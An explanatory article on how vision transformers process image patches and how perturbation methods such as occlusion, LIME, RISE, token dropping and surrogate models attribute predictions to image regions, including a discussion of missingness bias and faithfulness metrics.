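# Finding the image regions that drive vision transformer predictions: perturbation and dependence methods

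## How vision transformers read images and how hiding regions tests them

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares, turning each square into a vector and updating each vector with information from the others. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted the design from language processing, where it treats a sentence as a sequence of words, in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Most earlier image classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the image and combine local details into larger patterns. Given enough training images, the transformer matched or outperformed them on several benchmarks. Its best version reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

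An image classifier may label a photograph "wolf" because of the animal or because of the snow behind it, and we can't tell which from its accuracy. An attribution map scores how much each patch or pixel in one image matters to the prediction of one class. Perturbation methods build these maps by hiding or removing regions and recording how the class score changes. Dependence methods, a statistical type of perturbation method, measure how strongly the class score varies with each region's visibility.

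### From patches to a prediction

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ with patches of side $P$ yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches, so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches yields $14 \times 14 = 196$. If the image is in colour, each of these patches holds $16 \times 16 \times 3 = 768$ numbers. A learned matrix $\mathbf{E}$ maps them to a vector of fixed length $D$, called the patch's token.

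The network then adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. Without it, the prediction would be the same for a photograph and for its patches in scrambled order. One more token, the class token, has no patch behind it and starts out identical for every image. With $\mathbf{x}_p^i$ for the pixels of patch $i$, the input to the first layer is

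$$\mathbf{z}_0 = [\mathbf{x}_{\text{class}};\ \mathbf{x}_p^1\mathbf{E};\ \dots;\ \mathbf{x}_p^N\mathbf{E}] + \mathbf{E}_{pos}.$$

These 197 tokens pass through a stack of layers, 12 in ViT-Base, the smallest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe. Each layer has two steps:

$$h_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MSA}\big(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})\big), \qquad z_\ell = h_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\big).$$

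LN rescales each token. The MLP is a small two-layer network that works on every token separately. The first term on each right-hand side is a residual connection, which carries a token's earlier content forward. MSA, multi-head self-attention, is the only step in which tokens exchange information. In it, each token $i$ produces a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and the layer computes

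$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $d_h$ is the length of a key. The weights $A_{ij}$ sum to one over $j$, and token $i$ "attends to" token $j$ to the degree $A_{ij}$. Several heads, 12 in ViT-Base, do this in parallel with their own learned matrices. After the last layer a linear classifier turns the class token into one score per class.

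Self-attention in a vision transformer can combine information from the whole image from the first layer on, whereas an early convolutional layer combines only neighbouring pixels. A token halfway through a transformer therefore already holds content from all over the image. The transformer's equations also work with any number of tokens, and each token carries its own position embedding, so an experimenter can delete some tokens and run the network on the rest. A standard convolutional network needs a full grid of pixels, so hiding a region from it means replacing that region's pixels with other values.

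### Attention weights and gradients as indirect evidence

The class token's attention weights in a single layer are an incomplete attribution map because they don't capture the mixing in the layers below, even though the classifier uses only that token's final state. Attention rollout is meant to correct for this by multiplying the layers' attention matrices together. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, write it as $R_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I)R_{\ell-1}$ with $R_0 = I$, where $A_\ell$ is layer $\ell$'s attention matrix averaged over heads and the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection. The class token's row of the last $R$ gives one number per patch.

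Both versions leave out most of the computation. A large weight on a short value vector contributes little, the MLPs can amplify or cancel attention's output, and the weights are the same for every class. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, treat attention as only one component in a chain of nonlinear operations. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes two related results from language models. Jain and Wallace found that attention patterns very different from the learned ones could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended tokens often changed the output little, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes severely damaged it.

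A token deep in a vision transformer no longer represents only its own patch. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, note that the patch where an internal feature is active may not be what causes the activation. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) documents an extreme case in large, well-trained models, where a few patch tokens grow to unusually large norms, lose their local content and store information about the whole image. A classifier given just one of these tokens predicts the image's class far more accurately than one given an ordinary patch token.

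Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, measured how much attention such patches receive. They used DINOv2-L, a large transformer trained without class labels, and selected the background patches that received more attention from the class token than any patch containing part of the object. Across 100 photographs, these patches received 0.286 of the class token's final-layer attention, compared with 0.415 for the object and 0.221 for ordinary background. They attended heavily to the class token around layers 13 to 15, their norms rose sharply around layer 17, and the class token's attention concentrated on them after that. When Ma and colleagues blocked all attention from patches to the class token, the share received by these patches fell to 0.115. High attention to a patch of sky may therefore reflect what the network has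 stored there rather than anything about the sky.

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) compared such maps directly with hiding. Their main models answer questions about chest X-rays in words rather than simply classifying them, but the maps are of the same kind. For 474 X-rays, they greyed out each of 256 patches in turn and recorded how far the answer's margin moved. In the base version of MedGemma-4B, the rank correlation between the map and the size of this movement was −0.26 for raw attention, −0.26 for rollout and −0.28 for integrated gradients, a method that accumulates gradients along a path from a blank image. On a second set of X-rays, the correlation for attention was +0.06. These figures show no dependable relation, not even an inverse one. Greying out one patch at a time is also an imperfect test, as the three-patch example below shows. *Token-Based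 Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), which tried attention maps as a less compute-intensive substitute for discarding tokens, recommends them only as qualitative pictures.

Gradients come closer to measuring reliance, since they measure how fast the class score $F_c$ changes with each pixel. The simplest gradient map is $|\partial F_c(x)/\partial x|$. It describes only infinitesimal changes, and *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) points out that gradients often vanish when the score is near its maximum. If the score is a softmax probability $p$, its derivative with respect to the raw score of the same class is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. The gradient map for a very confident prediction can therefore be almost blank, even over an object that would change the prediction if it were covered.

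Hiding a region makes a finite change to the image, which then passes through the whole network, so the difference in the score reflects every value vector, MLP and stored token along the way. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) trace the logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are the same except that one lacks the factor being tested. They also show that 26 published methods differ only in how they remove a feature, which output they observe and how they summarise the results. Keeping everything else the same is hard with images, because a black square adds a new element to the picture and may shift the prediction by itself.

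### The general recipe

For an image, the common procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the regions. Patches are the natural unit for a transformer. Other methods use larger grid cells or superpixels, which are connected areas of similar pixels.
2. Choose the masks. With $d$ regions, a mask is a list $m \in \{0,1\}^d$, where $m_i = 1$ means that region $i$ is visible. For 196 patches there are $2^{196}$, or about $10^{59}$, possible masks, so in practice one takes a small fixed set or a random sample.
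3. Hide the regions. One way is to paint a baseline value $\mu$ over them: $x_m = u(m) \odot x + (1 - u(m))\,\mu$, where $u(m)$ is the mask enlarged to the size of the image and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. In a transformer one can instead delete the tokens, or stop every other token from attending to them.
4. Run the classifier on each altered image and record the class score, written $f(m)$ from here on.
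5. Aggregate the recorded scores into one number per region.

### Occlusion, LIME and RISE

Three methods from the years of convolutional networks still serve as the standard points of comparison.

Occlusion hides one region at a time. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across the image and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position. On a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made that probability drop sharply, and the top prediction became "tennis ball". On a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, yet the prediction was most sensitive to the wheel. Internal activity and reliance had come apart in a convolutional network as well. As a formula, the score of region $i$ is

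$$O_i = f(\mathbf{1}) - f(\mathbf{1} - e_i),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the mask that shows everything and $e_i$ has a one in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Leave-one-out is another name for it. With 196 patches it takes 197 runs of the classifier.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides many regions together and fits a simple model to the outcomes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, grey out random subsets of superpixels and look for the linear function $g$ of the mask that minimises

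$$\sum_{m} \pi(m)\,\big(f(m) - g(m)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi(m) = \exp\!\big(-D(x, x_m)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

The weight $\pi$ is larger for altered images that are closer to the original, as measured by the distance $D$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The penalty $\Omega$ allows at most $K$ non-zero coefficients. Each superpixel's coefficient is its attribution score. When Inception, a convolutional network from Google, labelled a picture of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", LIME marked the fretboard, which both instruments have.

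Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on text classifiers that could use at most ten words for any one review, so the correct explanations were known. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. A procedure that removed one word at a time did substantially worse on decision trees, because changing a single word often had no effect on the prediction. LIME cannot explain some predictions, however many samples it uses. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", the presence or absence of superpixels cannot express the reason.

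RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) dispenses with the linear model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the average class score over random masks $M$ in which that pixel is visible, and estimate it from $N$ samples:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big] \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(M_k)\,M_k(\lambda).$$

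To make each mask, Petsiuk and colleagues switch each cell of a 7 by 7 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. Masking each pixel independently would require far more samples, and tiny scattered changes can disrupt a classifier's output on their own. They used 4,000 masks per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, both convolutional networks.

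Occlusion, LIME and RISE need only the classifier's input and output, so they run on a transformer without modification, but their settings fit it less well. One RISE cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, the area of four patches, and the masks' soft edges and random shifts leave many patches partly dimmed. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks and found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers.

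### A classifier with three patches

A made-up classifier shows how the three methods can give different results for a model whose behaviour is fully known. The image has patches A, B and C. The class score is 0.9 if A or B is visible and 0.1 otherwise, so C has no effect. For example, the class could be "cat", with A and B each showing one eye.

When occlusion hides only A, the score stays at 0.9 because B is still visible. Hiding only B doesn't change the score either, because A is still visible, and hiding only C also has no effect. Occlusion therefore assigns all three patches an importance of 0, although hiding A and B together would lower the score by 0.8.

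For RISE, let each patch be visible with probability one half. Whenever A is visible the score is 0.9, so $S(A) = 0.9$, and likewise for B. When C is visible, at least one of A and B is visible too in three cases out of four:

$$S(C) = \tfrac{3}{4}\times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 0.1 = 0.7.$$

If LIME weights all eight masks equally, with the limit on coefficients removed and a constant term allowed, the best linear fit is $0.3 + 0.4\,m_A + 0.4\,m_B$.

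| Patch | Occlusion | LIME, equal weights | RISE, half visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The zeros from occlusion correctly show that the classifier loses nothing when one of these patches is removed and everything else stays. They are misleading only if read as showing that the classifier doesn't use those patches.

RISE ranks the patches correctly, but it gives a patch with no influence a high score of 0.7. This is the average of $f$ over all masks, and every irrelevant patch receives it. Subtracting the average gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0. Without this subtraction, estimates from a small sample of masks are noisy, because RISE divides by the expected number of masks that leave a patch visible, not the actual number. If C happens to be visible in 55 of 100 masks, and the average score in those 55 is still 0.7, its estimate rises to 0.77.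 Petsiuk and colleagues report that sampling sometimes leaves background noise in their maps.

The gap between A and C also depends on the share of visible patches. If each patch is visible with probability $p$, the gap is $0.8(1-p)^2$. This is 0.2 when half the image is visible, but only 0.008 at $p = 0.9$, because A and B are rarely hidden together.

LIME scores the irrelevant patch correctly but misses the relation between A and B. Its fitted line gives 1.1 when both are visible and 0.7 when only one is, while the true score is 0.9 in each case. The line adds a separate contribution for each patch, so it cannot represent "either is enough". The part of a joint effect that separate effects do not explain is called an interaction.

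### Faithfulness, plausibility and the scores that test a map

Nobody knows the exact rule a real network follows, so an attribution map needs testing. An obvious test is to check whether the map highlights the object. The pointing game, for example, counts a hit if the map's highest value lies inside a box a person has drawn around the object.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They argue that human judgement is the wrong test of faithfulness because it measures plausibility; people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and need no explanation. They also think that perfect faithfulness is unattainable and that researchers should treat faithfulness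 as a matter of degree.

A map can outline the object in an image without showing what the classifier relied on. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. If it labelled a husky in snow "wolf", a map outlining the dog would look sensible but be wrong, because the classifier relied on the snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's maps, the numbers were 3 and 25. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same point about a car on a road: if the classifier relies partly on the road, scoring maps by their overlap with a box around the car penalises a map that correctly marks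 the road. Overlap with the object is evidence of faithfulness only if the experimenter already has grounds to believe that the classifier relies on the object.

Tests of faithfulness therefore use the classifier itself. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two scores that most later work reports. The deletion score removes pixels from most to least important and measures the area under the curve of the class score against the fraction removed. A steep fall gives a small area, so lower is better. The insertion score starts from a heavily blurred image, restores pixels in the same order and measures the area under the rising curve, so higher is better. The image starts blurred rather than blank because a sharp-edged patch on a plain background can look like an object. For example, the classifier may mistake an oval patch for a balloon.

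The areas below are for the three-patch classifier, with straight lines joining the points of each curve and a score of 0.1 for the empty image.

| Order | Class score as patches go | Deletion | Class score as patches return | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.77 |
| A, C, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.77 |
| C, A, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.50 |

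The first deletion value is $\tfrac{1}{3}(0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.50$, the average height of the three segments. A map gets the best deletion score only if it ranks both A and B ahead of C, but it gets the best insertion score if it ranks either of them first. Occlusion's map is all zeros, so its result would depend on how the software breaks ties. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, Petsiuk and colleagues report deletion and insertion scores of 0.108 and 0.727 for RISE, 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME, and 0.142 and 0.662 for a sliding-window form of occlusion. Both metrics rank the three methods in the same order here, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

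Faithfulness correlation uses the sizes of the attribution scores, not only their order. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) compute it in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* by drawing random feature sets of one fixed size and replacing the features in each set with baseline values. They then correlate the summed attribution scores with the resulting drop in the output across sets.

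Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced ROAR, short for remove and retrain, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR tests a map of pixel importance by replacing the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the mean colour, then training a new network from scratch. A larger loss of accuracy is taken to indicate a better map. Retraining is meant to separate the effect of lost information from that of unfamiliar input. With 90% of the pixels replaced at random, a ResNet-50 trained on intact images fell from 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet to 0.5%, while one trained on the altered images still reached 63.53%. However, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that blurrier maps tend to score better without carrying more information about the model.

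## Removing patches: blacked-out pixels against dropped tokens

Perturbation methods attribute the change in the class score to the content they hide, but the black square or other replacement can affect the score too. Missingness bias is the part of the change caused by how a region is hidden rather than by the loss of its content. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. When they blacked out parts of a flatworm photograph, ResNet-50's prediction became "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the mask. Scattered black squares resemble a crossword, so the network was probably classifying the mask along with the rest of the picture.

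To avoid replacement pixels altogether, Jain and colleagues proposed using a vision transformer and deleting the tokens of the hidden patches.

### How token dropping and attention masking work

Token dropping changes the normal run of the network at only one point:

1. Cut the whole image into patches and turn each patch into a token.
2. Add the position embeddings.
3. Delete the tokens of the hidden patches.
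4. Pass the class token and the remaining tokens through all the layers, and compute the class scores from the class token as usual.

Each token receives its position before the deletion, so the remaining patches keep their places in the grid. With half of 196 patches hidden, the layers process 99 tokens instead of 197. If a hidden region covers only part of a patch, as a superpixel often does, Jain and colleagues drop the whole token, so the transformer loses slightly more of the image than a convolutional network with the same region blacked out.

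Images in one batch may have different numbers of visible patches, while the hardware works best on arrays of equal size. Attention masking solves this by keeping every token but stopping the others from attending to the hidden ones. In the earlier notation, with $m_j = 1$ for a visible token and 0 for a hidden one, the masked weights that Covert and colleagues use in their work on vision transformers are

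$$A_{ij} = \frac{m_j\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_l m_l\exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_h})}.$$

Attention masking subtracts a very large number from the hidden tokens' scores before the softmax. Suppose a token attends to three others with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Masking the third gives 0.625, 0.375 and 0, which still sum to one. Setting the third weight to zero after the softmax would give 0.5, 0.3 and 0, which sum to only 0.8, so the output would shrink.

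The mask has to apply in every layer. The network still updates the hidden tokens, but no visible token receives information from them, so the class token ends up exactly as it would after deletion. Some transformers average all the final tokens instead of using a class token, and their average must exclude the hidden tokens.

Blacking out a patch removes much less than dropping its token does. If the patch's pixel values are zero, the product $\mathbf{x}_p\mathbf{E}$ is also zero, so its token starts as only its position embedding. Through attention, the token still collects information from the other tokens and passes it on.

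Patches must also be removed before the first attention layer, because deeper tokens already contain information from the rest of the image. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) compared early and late masking on Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the training images show water birds on water or land birds on land. The hardest test images reverse this pairing. When the mask followed the bird's true outline, accuracy on the worst group was 97.2% with early masking and 84.0% with late masking, which covered the background only after information about it had spread to the bird's tokens.

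### What the positions still reveal

Token dropping and attention masking remove a patch's content, but the positions carried by the visible tokens still show which patches are missing. If the experimenter chooses patches at random, the pattern of gaps is unrelated to the class, but if the choice follows an attribution map, the gaps may trace the object. For example, removing exactly the patches that contain a giraffe leaves a gap in the shape of a giraffe.

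*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) reports the same problem with pixels, where a mask that follows an object's contours often leaves a silhouette from which the model can recognise the object. A rectangular mask hides the silhouette but may also cover neighbouring objects. Aniraj and colleagues note a related risk in systems that train one network to choose the visible regions and another to classify them. The first network can encode the class in the pattern of regions it selects.

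Covert and colleagues found signs of such a leak in a version of ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, where several competing methods scored better than their own Shapley-based maps. They then retrained the network without position embeddings, so that it could detect blank patches but not their positions. This time, accuracy fell fastest with their own maps when only a few patches were missing. The network with position embeddings had apparently been using the shape and position of the blank area. A network has to learn to use such clues, so the leak is most serious when the network is trained with masks that depend on the image.

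### ResNet-50 against ViT-S

For their main comparison, Jain and colleagues used every fifth image of ImageNet's validation set, 10,000 in total. They blacked out 16 by 16 patches for ResNet-50, which has 26 million parameters, and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, which has 22 million. They had trained both networks on ImageNet with the same basic augmentation of random crops and horizontal flips. They removed patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first, and used a ResNet-50's gradient map to rank the patches by salience for both networks.

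Jain and colleagues first measured the distribution of predictions across all images. ImageNet's classes are about equally common, so an accurate classifier spreads its predictions almost evenly over them. After they blacked out a random half of each image, ResNet-50's predictions became concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They measured this shift by the entropy $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of images assigned to class $c$. The entropy fell sharply for ResNet-50 but stayed high for ViT-S.

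They also counted how often the prediction for an individual image changed. ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. Losing some background should seldom change a prediction, so the black patches themselves are the more likely cause. ViT-S kept most of its original predictions even with large parts of the image removed.

A changed prediction may still be sensible, as when "husky" becomes "malamute" once the face is hidden. Jain and colleagues therefore took the images whose prediction had changed and measured how close the new class was to the old one in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. With a quarter of the image blacked out, ResNet-50's new predictions were already largely unrelated to the original ones, while those of ViT-S remained related. In the flatworm example, the transformer's prediction changed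 only once, to "sea slug".

Other replacement colours and random noise gave similar results for ResNet-50, as did removing superpixels instead of patches. Blurring caused less bias, but it also removes less information. Jain and colleagues could still roughly identify the class of a fully blurred image.

The main comparison changes both the network and the removal method, so it can't separate their effects. An additional experiment in the appendix does so by blacking out pixels for ViT-S as well. With blacked-out pixels, ViT-S still showed far less bias than ResNet-50 on all three measures, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself or its training, rather than from dropping tokens.

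### Consequences for LIME

LIME depends on predictions for heavily masked images, so Jain and colleagues used it to test how much the bias carries over into explanations. They ran it with 1,000 masks per image and eight baseline colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the two sets of $k$ top-ranked patches by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared patches divided by the number that appear in either set. Two sets of 20 patches with ten in common have a similarity of $10/30 \approx 0.33$. Two random sets of 20 out of 196 patches share about two, which gives roughly 0.05.

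The maps for ResNet-50 agreed barely more than random maps did, so an arbitrary choice of colour largely determined which patches LIME ranked highest. Token dropping gave perfect agreement for ViT-S, but only because it uses no colour. That agreement does not show that the maps describe the classifier correctly.

The top-k ablation test is more informative. It removes the $k$ highest-ranked patches and checks whether the prediction changes. Jain and colleagues ranked the patches for each network in four ways: by the network's own LIME map, by the map from the same architecture trained with a different random seed, by the map from the other architecture, and at random. On ResNet-50, all four rankings flipped the predictions at about the same rate. On ViT-S, the network's own map flipped the most predictions, followed by the map from the ViT-S trained with a different seed, while the ResNet-50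 map and the random ranking had little effect.

Almost any set of black patches changed ResNet-50's prediction, so the test could not have identified a good LIME map. The failure on ResNet-50 therefore doesn't prove that its maps were worthless. When Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out at random, the test distinguished between the four maps and ranked the network's own first. The retraining had probably improved the maps too, because LIME relies on the same kind of masked image.

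Like LIME, Fong and Vedaldi's method, which optimises a mask directly for each image, did no better than a random ranking on the ordinary ResNet-50. Token dropping can't replace the black pixels in this method, because the optimisation needs partly visible patches and a token is either present or absent.

### Tolerance of occlusion and the one-patch test

Earlier experiments had shown that transformers can classify many images correctly with much of the content missing. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) set random patches to zero in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. With half of each image removed, ResNet-50 reached 0.1% accuracy, while DeiT-S, a transformer of nearly the same size, reached 70%. The larger DeiT-B classified 37% of the images correctly with 90% removed.

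Naseer and colleagues also compared the networks' final features for intact and occluded images. With half the patches missing, the correlation was 0.77 for DeiT-B's class token and 0.13 for the ResNet-50 features. With 75% missing, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.07. The transformer therefore produced similar features from the remaining patches, and its deeper layers attended mainly to those patches.

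These networks differed in training as well as architecture. DeiT models train with heavy data augmentation, which the original ResNet recipe lacks. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, removed this difference by training ResNet-50 with the same settings as DeiT-small. They then damaged random patches with 15 kinds of severe natural corruption, including noise and blur. The table gives the share of images misclassified after this damage, among those both networks classified correctly when intact.

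| Corrupted patches, of 196 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96 | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 160 | 43.4% | 22.1% |
| 196 | 49.8% | 38.9% |

The transformer is still ahead, but by a much smaller margin than in the experiments of Naseer and colleagues. The two results aren't directly comparable, since a corrupted patch keeps some of its content and a zeroed patch keeps none. Convolution alone doesn't explain the collapse of ResNet-50, because ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, did much better in a similar patch-removal test in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024). Under the heaviest occlusion, accuracy was about 1% for ResNet-50, 58% for ConvNeXt-T and 77% for ViT-S. Conclusions about missingness bias drawn from ResNet-50 may therefore exaggerate the problem for convolutional networks in general.

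The most relevant finding for explanations is Gu and colleagues' report that corrupting around four patches hardly affected either network. Occluding a single 16 by 16 patch removes only 0.5% of the image, so a transformer's score will usually barely change, and the patches are ranked on tiny differences. Redundancy makes this worse, as it did for patches A and B in the three-patch classifier.

The scores Covert and colleagues report for leave-one-out fit this account. They used ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. On ImageNette, leave-one-out had a deletion score of 0.917, little better than the 0.951 for random rankings, while RISE reached 0.860. Its faithfulness correlation was 0.140, compared with 0.704 for RISE. Leave-one-out did better on the X-rays, with a deletion score of 0.694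 against 0.847 for random rankings. An abnormality may occupy only a small area of an X-ray, which would leave fewer substitutes for the patches that show it.

Vision transformers tolerate missing patches, but a single patch can still change their predictions. Gu and colleagues also optimised the pixels of one patch to cause an error, which fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. They attribute the difference to attention, because in their attention-rollout maps DeiT attended less to naturally corrupted patches but strongly to adversarial ones. Rollout is an incomplete guide, but the error rates alone show that replacing a patch can affect the prediction far more than removing it.

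Choosing how many patches to hide is therefore a trade-off. Hiding one patch causes little missingness bias but also produces little signal. Hiding many at once reveals joint effects, but the resulting images are unlike any in the training set.

### Removal with and without fine-tuning

Covert and colleagues measured this price for ViT-Base classifiers. They hid growing numbers of random patches and compared the new class probabilities with those for the full image. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

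$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Five removal methods used the classifier as it was: attention masking before the softmax, masking after it, setting pixels to zero, setting token embeddings to zero, and inserting random patches from other images. Two more used classifiers that had first been fine-tuned on partly hidden images, one with attention masking and one with zeroed pixels.

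Most of the methods did well with fewer than a quarter of the patches missing, or about 49 of 196. As more were removed, the predictions of the classifiers without fine-tuning moved further from the originals. The methods did best on ImageNette, probably because its objects are large. The two versions fine-tuned with missing patches were best at every level and about equally good, so after fine-tuning it made little difference whether the patches were masked out or black.

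Covert and colleagues call the fine-tuned copy a surrogate. With $f(x)$ for the original classifier's probabilities on the full image and $g(x_s)$ for the surrogate's probabilities when only the patches in set $s$ are visible, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_s)\big)\big].$$

For each image, the training procedure draws the number of visible patches uniformly from zero to all, then chooses that many at random. The loss trains the surrogate to match the original classifier's prediction, right or wrong, from the visible patches, without using true labels.

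Often that can't succeed completely, because the same visible patches may belong to images with different predictions. For a fixed $x_s$, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_s))\mid x_s\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid x_s]\,\|\,g(x_s)\big) + \text{constant}.$$

The constant reflects what nobody could know from the visible patches, and it doesn't depend on $g$. The remaining part is zero when

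$$g^*(x_s) = \mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid x_s].$$

The best possible surrogate thus gives the original classifier's average prediction over all images that share the visible patches. The equation also justifies the removal experiment. Even perfect removal would cause some divergence from the full-image prediction, but this divergence is the same for every method at a given number of hidden patches, so differences between the methods reflect how well they handle the missing content.

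### Whether the surrogate is still the same model

An explanation computed from a surrogate describes a network with different weights from the original. Jain and colleagues raise this objection to retraining in general, since findings about the retrained network might not hold for the original. Training with this loss reduces the concern somewhat, because when every patch is visible, the average in the last equation covers a single image and the ideal surrogate agrees exactly with the original. Comparing the two networks' outputs on intact images shows how closely a real surrogate matches the original.

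Agreement on intact images doesn't settle the matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose a classifier looks only at the animal and gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 for every wolf and 0.1 for every husky. Half of all the images show wolves, but among those with a certain snowy background the share is 90%. With nothing visible, the ideal surrogate gives "wolf" a probability of 0.5. With only the snow visible, it gives

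$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

Revealing the snow raises the surrogate's score by 0.32, although the original classifier does not use snow. The surrogate has learned that snow predicts what the hidden patches contain. An attribution map based on the surrogate may therefore mark a region that helps predict the classifier's output but plays no part in producing it. This is a serious error when the map is used to check whether the classifier relies on the background.

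Preserving the original classifier doesn't solve this problem. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) combines the classifier and an explanation component in one network, and compares the network's outputs with the original's to confirm that the predictions are unchanged. But the explanation component still learns from a surrogate's scores on masked images.

Jain and colleagues concluded that transformers need no retraining to handle dropped tokens. They trained a second ViT-S with half the tokens dropped at random and found that its predictions flipped at much the same rate as those of the ordinary ViT-S. If so, researchers can study the original network directly instead of a retrained substitute. The drift that Covert and colleagues observed in transformers without fine-tuning is evidence against this conclusion.

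The results may conflict partly because the groups measured different things. If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.95 to 0.55 in a two-class problem, the predicted class stays the same, but the KL divergence is about 0.41. LIME and Shapley values use the class scores, so they register such a fall. The difference in measures can't be the whole explanation, since Covert and colleagues saw a similar pattern in accuracy. The groups also used different datasets, model sizes and training procedures, and neither ran the other's test on the same networks.

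When a method hides only a few patches at a time, it is better to compute the map with the original transformer, because the drift is small and the surrogate adds its own distortion. LIME and RISE typically hide about half the image, and Shapley values require predictions from nearly empty images. The original's scores are less trustworthy on such images, so it makes sense to compute the map with both networks. A region that ranks highly only with the surrogate may be a correlate, like the snow.

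### Measuring and correcting the bias since 2025

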